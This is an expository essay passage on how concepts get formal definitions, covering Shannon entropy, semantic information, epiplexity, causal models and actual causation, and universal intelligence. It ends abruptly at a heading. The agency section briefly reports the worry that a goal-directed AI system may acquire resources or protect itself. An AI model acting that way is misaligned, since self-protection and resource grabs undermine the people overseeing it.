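Shannon put little weight on the uniqueness proof. He wrote that it was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and served mainly to make his definitions plausible. He said the real justification for the definitions would lie in their implications. The most important of these were two theorems about codes.

The source coding theorem concerns compression. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. To report the winners of many races in binary digits, we need three digits per race if every horse has a code of the same length. But we can give the favourite the code 0, the next three horses 10, 110 and 1110, and the four outsiders six-digit codes that begin with 1111. No code is the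 beginning of another, so the receiver knows where each one ends. The average is then ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + 1/16 × 4 + 4/64 × 6 = 2 digits per race, which equals the entropy.

No code that the receiver can decode without ambiguity has an average length below the entropy. When the probabilities aren't all powers of 1/2, we can get as close to the entropy as we like by coding long runs of results together. Bédard derives the formula by finding the code lengths that give the shortest average message, without using Shannon's three requirements. Entropy therefore also does well on the agreement test, and each derivation has its own justification. The code lengths also explain the consistency requirement. If we sometimes have to send a second message after the first, the average total length is the average length of the first plus the average length of the second times the probability that we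 send it.

The other theorem concerns noise. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits per second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and one in every hundred arrives wrong. Shannon argued that this line transmits less than 990 bits per second, even though 990 digits arrive correctly. He considered a line so noisy that its output has nothing to do with its input. Half the digits would still be right by chance, so counting correct digits would give a rate of 500 bits per second, though the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

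The mistake is to ignore that the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon instead subtracted the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what was sent, which here is 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits per second, and got 919 bits per second. The same calculation gives zero for the useless line. He also proved that a second, noiseless line would have to carry at least 81 bits per second for the receiver to correct practically all the errors, and that this rate is enough.

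A line's capacity is the largest such rate over all possible ways of using it. The channel coding theorem states that if a source produces information no faster than the capacity, some code makes errors as rare as we like, and that if it produces information faster, no code does. This was surprising because sending everything three times reduces errors but cuts the speed to a third, so one would expect the speed to fall towards zero as we demand fewer errors.

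Shannon proved that good codes exist without constructing one. He averaged the error rate over codes chosen at random and showed that the average was small, so at least one code must have an error rate that low. He also gave one exact example, using a method of Richard Hamming's. In this example, noise changes at most one digit in each block of seven, and the eight possibilities (no error, or an error in one of seven places) are equally likely. Locating the error takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which leaves 4 of the block's 7 bits for the message. Hamming's code uses four digits for the message and three for checks, and the results of the checks, read as a binary number, give the position of the error.

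These theorems let engineers use the definition to answer questions they could already ask without it, such as how short a message can be and how fast a noisy line can carry messages. A quarter-century later, Pierce judged in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973) that Shannon's theory had cast about as much light on the communication engineer's problem as anyone could.

### Changing the requirements

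In 1961 the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi looked at what happens if we weaken the consistency requirement. He still required that the uncertainties of two independent choices add up, but allowed other ways of averaging. This gives a whole family of measures, one for each positive number α other than 1:

H_α = log₂(Σ pᵢ^α)/(1 − α).

As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon's. For α = 2 and the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, it gives 1.363 bits. If we split the choice in two as before, we get 1 + ½ × 0.848 = 1.424 bits, so the formula doesn't meet the consistency requirement.

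These other measures are useful. Suppose half the users of a website choose the same password and each of the others picks one at random from 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. The entropy of a user's password is a seemingly safe 1 + ½ × 100 = 51 bits, but an attacker who tries the common password gets into half the accounts on the first attempt. As α grows, Rényi's measure approaches −log₂ of the largest probability, which is 1 bit here. Cryptographers use this version because they care about the attacker's best guess, not the average length of a message. The uniqueness theorem is correct, but the right measure depends on whether the purpose calls for the consistency requirement.

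### Putting meaning back

It is easy to forget the stated scope of a definition when the defined word is as common as "information". By Shannon's estimate, English is about 50% redundant, meaning that the structure of the language determines about half of what we write. (One way to check this is to delete half the letters of a text and see whether someone can restore them.) So a page of letters typed at random has about twice the entropy of a page of English. That is the right comparison for how much a communication line must carry, but it would be absurd as a measure of what a reader learns.

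By the mid-1950s, people were applying the theory far beyond telephones and telegraphs. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the Institute of Radio Engineers' group on information theory, asked his colleagues whether they should extend their work to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied in 1956 with a short article, "The Bandwagon". Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes Shannon's warnings that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" and that it was not necessarily relevant to psychology or economics.

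Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, had already complained that people drew conclusions about meaning from a theory that officially did not cover it, so they defined a separate concept for what a sentence states. Their example was a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can be any of four kinds, so there are 4³ = 64 possible results. The content of a sentence is the set of results it rules out. "The first person is a young male and the second is a young female" leaves four results open and rules out 60.

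To turn content into an amount, they used a logical probability p, which for simplicity we can take to be the share of the 64 results that a sentence leaves open. They proposed two measures:

cont = 1 − p and inf = log₂(1/p).

For the sentence about the two young people, p is 4/64, so cont is 0.94 and inf is 4 bits.

They needed two measures because the amounts of information in two unrelated sentences should add up, but "unrelated" has more than one meaning. "The first person is male" and "the second person is male" are statistically independent. Each has an inf of 1 bit, and together they have 2 bits. Each has a cont of ½, but together they have only ¾, because both sentences rule out the cases in which both people are female.

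The cont values do add up (½ + ¼ = ¾) if the second sentence is instead "if the first person is male, so is the second", because no result is then ruled out twice. But the inf values don't add up, since the sentences have 1 and 0.415 bits separately and 2 bits together. Each kind of additivity seems obviously true, but none of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures has both, so they left additivity out of their formal requirements.

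Carnap and Bar-Hillel did require that if one sentence logically implies another, it carries at least as much information. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so it must carry the most information. "The first person is male and not male" rules out all 64 results, which gives it a cont of 1 and an infinite inf. They accepted this, replying that information in their sense need not be true and that a contradiction "asserts too much; it is too informative to be true".

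Few people have found this reply satisfying. The definition fails the case test on an easy example because it meets one of its own requirements. Shannon's theory avoids the problem because its probabilities cover only messages that a source might send.

In 2004, Floridi proposed a repair in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*. He held that false information is not information, just as a false policeman is not a policeman. He gave each sentence a discrepancy ϑ between −1 and 1, measuring how far it is from describing the actual situation exactly. An exact description has a discrepancy of 0. Vague truths have positive values, rising to 1 for a tautology, and falsehoods have negative values, falling to −1 for a contradiction. The degree of informativeness is 1 − ϑ², so tautologies and contradictions both get 0.

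Requirements also determine this formula. Floridi requires that informativeness be 1 when ϑ is 0, that it be 0 when ϑ is 1 or −1, and that its slope change at a constant rate. The last requirement makes the formula a quadratic, and the three values determine which one. This uniqueness is much less impressive than Shannon's, because there is little reason to require a constant rate except that it is simple and treats all elementary statements alike. Floridi presents solving the paradox as his main result, but he designed the measure to solve it.

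The measure of discrepancy also has a flaw. Floridi scores a false description made up of elementary statements by the proportion of those statements that are wrong. A census report that gets all six facts wrong therefore scores −1, but under his own conditions only contradictions should score −1, and the report is not a contradiction because it could have been true.

Floridi distinguishes being informative from being information. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) shows why he needs the distinction. If 200 people are coming to dinner, a caterer would rather hear the false "201 people are coming" than the true "between 100 and 200 people are coming". Other philosophers measure information by closeness to the truth, which also avoids the paradox but allows false sentences to carry information. Philosophers still disagree about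 whether information must be true, and the question may belong to Carnap's first phase, in which we choose which use of the word to define. Shannon wrote in 1950 that a single concept of information would hardly cover all the possible applications.

### Observers who cannot compute everything

Floridi's measure, like Carnap and Bar-Hillel's, assigns no information to a logical truth. For Carnap and Bar-Hillel, even "17 × 19 = 323" carries none. They explained this by imagining an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics, but they allowed that the sentence might tell a real person a good deal. Philosophers call the failure to explain what we learn from deduction the "scandal of deduction".

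Shannon noticed a similar gap in his own theory. A machine that prints the digits of π has zero entropy, because its output is certain. In principle nobody needs to send the digits, since the receiver can build a second machine to calculate them. He added that this may be impractical, in which case we may choose to treat the digits as random.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a definition while trying to explain what machine-learning systems learn from data. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned to play at a superhuman level from only the rules and its own practice games. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, and in Shannon's theory deterministic processing can't add information, so it's hard to say where all the information in the trained network came from.

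Their definition considers every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible values of some data X and runs within a time limit T. From these, it selects the program P* that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can find. The second term, calculated for P*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to that observer.

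Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign them all the same probability. An endlessly repeated 01 has little of either. The new measure differs from the old ones on the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. If the generator turns 256 random bits into a million, the Shannon entropy of the result is at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy is nearly the length of the output, while the epiplexity stays close to a constant. This matches the experience of a real observer, who could not tell the output from coin tosses.

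The proof that high epiplexity is possible is much weaker. The paper proves that epiplexity can grow at least in proportion to log n for data of n bits, assuming, as modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But log₂ n is only about 40 when n is a trillion. For real data, the paper relies on estimates from neural networks. The simplest is the area between the curve of a network's prediction error during training and the error's final level. The paper reports that such estimates track performance on later tasks and help explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images.

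They also state a limit much like Shannon's, that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether the structure is relevant to a particular task.

Other researchers took up the word within months. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies it to markets and shows how much the value depends on what the observer knows. A risk model can learn a lot from a simulated financial crisis, but the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse if we give the model the simulator's code. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the existing ways of estimating epiplexity don't provide a low-compute signal for training a network directly. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), "epiplexity" also stands for a different quantity, the information that an agent's internal state carries about its environment, with no time limit in the definition. Readers therefore have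 to check which definition an author is using.

### Reading the definition backwards

The alignment researcher Alex Turner has used entropy as a model of how to formalize a concept. He imagines someone stranded on a desert island who remembers that Shannon had a theory of information but isn't allowed to look it up, and who has to define information gain from scratch. The castaway first guesses that the information an observation o gives us about a hypothesis h is the increase in the hypothesis's probability, P(h | o) − P(h). This fits familiar cases, such as a friend telling us their address. But when astronomers found that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, the theory became less probable. By this definition they lost information about it, even though they had obviously learned something.

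Turner thinks the castaway erred by going only from the concept to the mathematics. He wants the formula to also bring the concept to mind for someone who knows it, even after its suggestive names are replaced with meaningless ones. The castaway's formula fails this test because a reader would see only a measure of growing confidence. Entropy does better because it is built from parts we already understand. The quantity −log p measures how surprising an event of probability p is, and entropy is the average surprise.

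He also recommends Shannon's other method of listing properties that the quantity must have and proving that nothing else has them. People who disagree about the definition can then argue about one property at a time. His own list for information includes that it is never negative, that predictable events carry none and that the amounts for independent events add up. For a single event, requirements like these lead to −log p, up to the choice of unit. But they don't determine how to average over events, and both Shannon's measure and Rényi's measures satisfy them.

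The two-way test is less exact than a uniqueness proof because its result depends on the reader. A physicist who saw −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ unlabeled might well think of heat before messages. But the test can expose a misleading name that a list of requirements doesn't rule out. Without its label, Carnap and Bar-Hillel's 1 − p suggests improbability, and it is not surprising that a contradiction is the most improbable sentence.

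## Causation: definitions tested by interventions and by example cases

Shannon could define information using only probabilities. Causation is much harder to define this way, because two things can be correlated without either causing the other. A storm is more probable when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down would not cause one.

People use the word "cause" both in general claims and in claims about particular events. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts the general claim "smoking causes lung cancer" with the claim that David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for 30 years. Philosophers call the relation in the claim about David actual causation. Researchers have used the same kind of equations to define both uses of the word, but have had far more success with the general one.

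### Interventions as changes to equations

The equations belong to structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from the 1990s. He built on work that goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Such a model has variables, an equation for each variable showing how others determine it, and a graph with an arrow from each variable to those whose equations use it.

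A set of medical records shows what the equations are for. Between 1972 and 1985, a group of London hospitals removed kidney stones from 350 patients by open surgery (treatment A) and from another 350 by a keyhole operation (treatment B). Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, give the numbers of successes:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
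| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment B looks better overall, but treatment A did better on small stones and on large ones. This happened because doctors gave A mostly to patients with large stones, who are harder to cure. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Let S be the size of the stone, T the treatment and R whether the patient recovers. The model is

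S = f₁(U₁)
T = f₂(S, U₂)
R = f₃(S, T, U₃),

where U₁, U₂ and U₃ stand for everything the model leaves out, and we assume that they are independent of one another. The graph has arrows from S to T, from S to R and from T to R. Each equation works in one direction only. The size of the stone affects the doctor's choice, but changing the doctor's choice wouldn't change the stone.

To find out what would happen if every patient had treatment A, we replace the second equation with T = A and leave the other two alone. Pearl writes this intervention as do(T = A). It removes the arrow from S to T, because the size of the stone no longer affects the treatment. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so the share who would recover is

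P(recovery | do(T = A)) = 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833.

The same calculation for B gives 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779. A therefore cures about 83% and B about 78%, almost exactly the reverse of the raw figures. The raw figure for A was low because it weighted large stones at 75%, their share among patients who had A.

The table alone doesn't justify this adjustment. Suppose the same numbers came from a comparison of two drugs, with rows for low and high blood pressure measured after treatment. If the drugs work partly by changing blood pressure, the arrow runs from treatment to blood pressure. Adjusting for blood pressure would remove part of the effect we wanted to measure, and the raw comparison would be right if nothing affected both the choice of drug and recovery. The probabilities are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only probabilities can give the right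 answer in both.

### What won acceptance

Experiments can check what these models predict. If a coin toss decides who gets which treatment, it replaces the equation for T, so a randomized trial carries out very nearly the operation that the definition describes. If a trial contradicted the figures of 83% and 78%, we would probably blame a missing variable rather than give up the definition. Bottou points out in *Confounding* that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the treatment and its success, and that taking it into account might reverse the conclusion again. So a trial tests a particular model, while the definition is supported because it describes what people who ran trials were already trying to measure.

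The theory also led to new results. In 1995 Pearl published the do-calculus, three rules for turning questions about interventions into questions about data. In the rules, x, y, z and w are values of the sets of variables X, Y, Z and W, and "irrelevant" means that a standard test on the graph shows that Y and Z are independent given X and W.

- Rule 1: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Z is irrelevant to Y once we delete all arrows into X.
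- Rule 2: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Z is irrelevant to Y once we delete all arrows into X and out of Z.
- Rule 3: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Z is irrelevant to Y once we delete all arrows into X and into those members of Z that don't affect W.

We can use these rules to derive the kidney-stone formula. By ordinary probability, P(r | do(t)) is the sum over both stone sizes of P(r | do(t), s) × P(s | do(t)). Rule 3 turns P(s | do(t)) into P(s), because treatment doesn't affect stone size. Rule 2 turns P(r | do(t), s) into P(r | t, s), because among patients with stones of the same size, nothing in the model affects both treatment and recovery. The resulting formula contains no interventions, so we can calculate it from the hospital records alone.

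For some questions no such derivation exists. Suppose nearly everyone who takes a certain pill recovers and hardly anyone else does, but an unrecorded trait might affect both who takes the pill and who recovers. The pill may work, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. Two models with the same graph fit the data equally well but disagree about the pill's effect, so the effect is unidentifiable.

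Pearl conjectured that his rules were complete, meaning that they can derive every effect that the graph and the data determine. Huang and Valtorta proved this in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012), first presented in 2006. They showed that the rules can reproduce every step of an algorithm they already had, which either calculates an effect or correctly reports that it is unidentifiable. They also showed that Rule 1 follows from the other two. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl independently proved completeness, and they extended the result to effects within a subgroup in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012).

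Whether the do-calculus is complete depends on the kind of data available. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, confirm the earlier completeness results but give a case outside their scope. In a model with four observed variables and a hidden one, the data cover three pairs of variables and together determine the probabilities for a fourth pair, yet no sequence of the rules derives those probabilities. (Their definition of a derivation doesn't allow steps that bring new quantities into the formula.) This limits what researchers can do with the calculus when they combine partial data sets, but it doesn't count against the definition of an intervention, because the gap is in the rules for deriving results.

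Structural models also largely agree with the older framework of potential outcomes, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 for randomized experiments and Donald Rubin extended to other data in 1974. In this framework, each patient has two outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and we see only one of them. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) explains that if treatment is independent of the potential outcomes among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the adjustment we used for the kidney stones gives the average effect. Epidemiologists had been making that adjustment since 1844.

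Pearl has written that a theorem in one framework is a theorem in the other, while critics reply that this comparison leaves out whatever structural models can't express. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, worked out the exact relation. A structural model can represent a set of potential outcomes if and only if we can extend the set to cover every intervention while satisfying two principles:

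- Composition: if Y would be y anyway, then forcing Y to be y changes nothing else.
- Reversibility: if forcing Z to be z makes Y equal y, and forcing Y to be y makes Z equal z, then Y equals y without either being forced.

Composition can fail in practice. Someone may be healthy at 70 kg, but less healthy if we kept them at 70 kg by locking the fridge. The variable "weight" seems too coarse, since it leaves out how the person came to have that weight. Ibeling and Icard proved that such failures can always be explained this way, because any set of potential outcomes is a coarser description of some set that a structural model can represent.

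Neyman's framework and Wright's diagrams began separately. Randomized experiments give independent support to their agreement, much as Turing's analysis did to the definitions of computability.

### Can we change one equation and leave the rest?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright rejected the assumption, known as modularity or autonomy, that each equation describes a mechanism we can alter by itself. A chapter of her book *Hunting Causes and Using Them* is titled "Modularity: it can – and generally does – fail". One of her examples is a car's carburettor, which mixes fuel with air. The shape of its chamber helps determine several relationships between the flows of fuel and air. An engineer who redesigns the chamber to change one relationship changes the others too, so the corresponding equations can't vary one at a time.

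Pearl replied that an intervention only has to override the mechanism, not alter it. Two falling objects both accelerate at g, and nobody can change gravity for only one of them. But we can catch one, which replaces its equation with "acceleration = 0" and leaves the other falling as before. He added that replacing an equation is a step in a calculation and doesn't assume that anyone has the technology to do it physically.

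Daniel Hausman and James Woodward had defended modularity differently, arguing that two mechanisms count as distinct only if one can in principle be disrupted without the other. On this view, equations that can't vary separately don't describe separate mechanisms. This makes modularity a safer assumption but a less informative one, because we still have to find out which real systems have separate mechanisms.

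Pearl's reply works as a defence of the definition, but Cartwright's objection still matters for prediction. Wang and colleagues, who cite her on this point, note that giving a treatment may change how patients behave or how doctors record the outcome. If hospitals sent every patient with a small stone for open surgery, overworked surgeons might no longer cure 93% of them. The third equation would have changed along with the second, and the calculated 83% would be wrong.

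Cartwright's other main objection is that causation is "one word, many things", so no single theory will cover it. She and Pearl argued about this in a journal in 2010, and *An Open Letter from Judea Pearl to Nancy Cartwright concerning "Causal Pluralism"* (Pearl 2010) continued the argument. Carnap judged a definition by its purpose, so he probably would not have minded if she was right. The theory of interventions does not address one use of the word, actual causation.

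### Which stone broke the bottle?

Wang and colleagues borrow an example that shows the gap between an average effect and the effect in a single case. Someone offers you $10,000 if you correctly predict a coin toss. You guess heads, and the coin lands tails. Repeated experiments would confirm that guessing heads instead of tails has no effect on your average winnings. But on this toss, guessing tails would have won you $10,000. Experiments can't check that claim directly, because nobody can repeat the same toss with a different guess.

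Lawyers test whether an act caused a particular event by asking whether the event would have happened without the act. A standard example shows how this "but-for" test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's stone would have shattered the bottle a moment later. So by the but-for test Suzy's throw didn't cause the bottle to shatter, though nearly everyone thinks it did.

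Joseph Halpern and Pearl proposed to apply the but-for test under altered circumstances. If Billy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have depended on Suzy. The obvious problem is that if Suzy hadn't thrown, it would have depended on Billy, and we don't want to count his throw as a cause. A model that has only the two throws and the bottle can't separate them, because they play the same role in it. Halpern and Pearl therefore added variables for whose stone hits:

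Suzy hits = Suzy throws
Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy doesn't hit
Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits.

The simplest version of the definition is the one Halpern published in 2015. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if

1. both actually happened;
2. for some set of other variables, if we freeze them at their actual values and change X, the outcome no longer happens;
3. no part of X = x is enough by itself to meet the first two conditions. (X can be several variables at once, and this condition keeps out irrelevant extras, such as a sneeze that accompanied the dropping of a cigarette.)

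Billy's stone didn't actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, neither stone hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we suppose instead that Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's stone still shatters the bottle whichever actual facts we hold fixed, so his throw isn't a cause.

### Three versions and their counterexamples

Halpern and Pearl needed several attempts to get this far. In 1998 Pearl proposed a definition based on what he called causal beams. It failed on an example in which a measure needs only one vote to pass and gets two, and a machine counts the votes. Under the definition, neither vote was a cause of any kind.

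The first Halpern–Pearl definition, from 2001, could handle the vote because it allowed us to set other variables to values they didn't actually have. In the bottle example, we can suppose that Billy never threw, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause. To keep Billy's throw from counting as well, the definition also required that the candidate cause still produce the outcome under the changed circumstances, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test because, if Suzy doesn't throw and we reset "Billy hits" to its actual value of "no", the bottle survives although Billy throws.

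In 2003, Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the 2001 definition. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. Surely A didn't cause the death. But the 2001 definition counted A's action as a cause, because if B had shot and C hadn't, the prisoner's life would have depended on whether A loaded the gun. The 2005 version required a candidate cause to produce the outcome even if we make only some of those changes. If we stop C from shooting but still have B not shoot, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's action doesn't count as a cause.

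The 2005 definition gives a counterintuitive result when an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote, and the target drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say the antidote didn't cause the survival. The 2005 definition counts it as a cause because survival would have depended on the antidote if the coffee had been poisoned. The 2015 definition doesn't, because it only lets us hold conditions fixed as they actually were, and the coffee wasn't poisoned.

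However, the antidote case has the same structure as one where people want a different answer. Suppose that lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and that either would have been enough to burn it down. The forest burns if there is lightning or if there is a match, just as the victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote. In each case, both conditions hold. Many people would call the lightning a cause of the fire but wouldn't call the antidote a cause of the survival, and no definition based only on these equations can give both answers. Under the 2015 definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause of the fire, and each is only part of it. Likewise, the antidote and the absence of poison are each only part of the cause of the survival.

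Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that there must be more to causation than structural equations. He therefore ruled out altered circumstances that are less normal than what actually happened, such as an assassin poisoning the coffee. The 2015 version still needs this restriction in places. Suppose the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we keep the poison and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival even though it also led to the poisoning. Halpern excludes this verdict because it would be abnormal for the assassin to add the poison without the antidote. But normality is itself an informal concept, and people can disagree about what is normal.

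The revisions made progress. Halpern proved that all three versions accept every cause that passes the ordinary but-for test, so they disagree only about cases with backups or more than one sufficient cause. The 2015 version is the strictest and the easiest to compute with. A computer can confirm that a single event is a cause by checking one suitable choice of variables to freeze, although finding that choice may take a long time.

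### Can examples settle the definition?

This is the most thorough use of the case test, with two decades of examples and a revision whenever a definition handled one badly. *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (Clark Glymour and colleagues, 2010) argued that the method can't succeed, because philosophers were generalizing from their intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible cases, almost all with very few variables, and larger cases produce new puzzles. The essay also questioned why anyone should treat these intuitions as authoritative. It didn't deny that a correct account might exist, but held that finding it would take a different method.

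If five people each vote for one of two options, there are 2³² possible rules for turning their votes into a decision, and 32 ways to vote under each rule. That makes about 137 billion cases. Even if we treat cases as the same when they differ only in how we label the voters and options, at least 17 million remain.

Glymour and colleagues chose an example with an odd voting rule. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay by the campfire. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four all disagree with the first, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority wins. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire, so the group goes on the round-up. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, all five votes are causes of that outcome, including the three for the campfire. Under the 2015 definition, only the first person's vote is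 a cause.

Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes are the causes, and he gets this answer by adding variables for which part of the rule decided the outcome. If we hold fixed that the second part didn't apply and change the second person's vote, the majority decides and everyone stays by the campfire. With the added variables, all three versions count both votes as causes.

This reply is reasonable up to a point, since whose stone hit the bottle and which part of the rule applied are real questions about what happened. But Halpern chose the extra variables after seeing that the simple model gave the wrong answer. If we can always add variables until the definition matches our judgment, no example can refute it. The choice of variables matters even in simple cases. Suppose an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin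 before the station. If one variable records which track the train takes, flipping the switch isn't a cause of its arrival. If separate variables record whether it went left and whether it went right, we can hold "it didn't go left" fixed, suppose that nobody flips the switch, and conclude that the train never arrives. Flipping the switch then counts as a cause, unless we appeal to normality again.

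Some example cases have no agreed verdict to test a definition against. Suppose one company dumps 100 kg of a pollutant in a river and another dumps 60 kg, when 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only the first company caused the deaths. Under the earlier definitions, the second company is also a cause if the first could have dumped, say, 50 kg instead. Halpern says the right answer isn't clear, though the law would usually hold both responsible. He suggests treating blame as a separate concept with its own definition.

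Halpern accepts much of the criticism. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and that the best hope is to show that it is useful. In their review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour describe the ultimate aim as a theory that people can apply to difficult cases in technology, the law and everyday life. By that standard, a few strange results about ranches might not matter. But if a definition's results depend on the choice of variables, each side in a lawsuit could choose variables that support its case.

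Researchers keep proposing new definitions. In a survey, Hitchcock (2021) listed 15 works that tried to refine Pearl's definitions and called the list incomplete. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) takes a more promising approach by starting from a use the concept could have, which is helping someone learn a causal model. This is closer to Carnap's method than to collecting intuitions. Its author still thinks the definition has to give defensible verdicts on the examples in the literature, because otherwise it might define a different interesting concept.

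Other recent work has shown that the definition doesn't depend on structural equations. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) defines an event as a cause if the outcome wouldn't have happened had the event not happened and some actually true statement still been true (again with a condition that removes irrelevant extras). For Suzy's throw, the statement is "Billy's stone didn't hit". *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) uses a different logical language, and its definition is equivalent to Halpern's whenever the model has no feedback. This is weak evidence by the agreement test, because the new definitions reuse Halpern's idea of holding actual facts fixed.

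In 2026 researchers were still checking definitions in much the same way. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses Suzy and Billy as its standard case. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026), which defines causes for systems that change continuously, concedes that nothing except perhaps examples can show that such a definition fits our intuitions. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that some philosophers have stopped looking for a single definition and argue for several.

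The same equations led to a widely accepted theory of what interventions do and a disputed account of what caused a particular event. Researchers can run a trial to test whether open surgery works better than keyhole surgery. But no experiment can settle whether the antidote saved the victim if they already agree about everything that happened and everything that would have happened otherwise. A definition of harm or deception based on actual causes is subject to the same dispute, while one that needs only the effects of interventions can avoid it.

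## Agency and goal-directedness: whether rival definitions agree

Informally, an agent is something that acts to achieve goals. People are the clearest examples. A falling rock is not an agent, although it reaches the ground every time. A chess program seems to try to win, at least while it plays. A thermostat is harder to classify, because it keeps a room at a chosen temperature but follows only one simple rule.

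Many safety arguments assume that some system is an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues give two examples in *Discovering Agents* (2022). A system that pursues its goals competently may do harm in situations its designers did not anticipate, and it may acquire resources or protect itself because this helps with almost any goal. Neither worry applies to a rock, and it isn't obvious whether either applies to a network trained to predict text.

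Several proposed definitions build on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. We take this stance when we predict what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them rationally. The stance works for a chess program but not for a thrown stone. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that if we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it wants to get there along a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly.

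### Universal intelligence

An earlier proposal took the notion of an agent for granted and measured how capable one is. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made each part exact. An environment is a computable rule that responds to actions with observations and rewards, and the goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

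Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ (at most 1), and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Deep Blue plays chess superbly, but it gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A crude learner scores higher by recording which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeating it, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

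This is a conceptual analysis, like Turing's account of the clerk, and its weighting is the step most open to criticism. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weights. The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would be a simple environment and Deep Blue would score better. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for very capable machines and simple languages, but had no elegant way to choose the language. K also cannot be calculated exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

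The formula's main limitation for alignment is that any rule for choosing actions counts as an agent, including a program that prints the digits of a number and ignores its surroundings.

### Agents and devices

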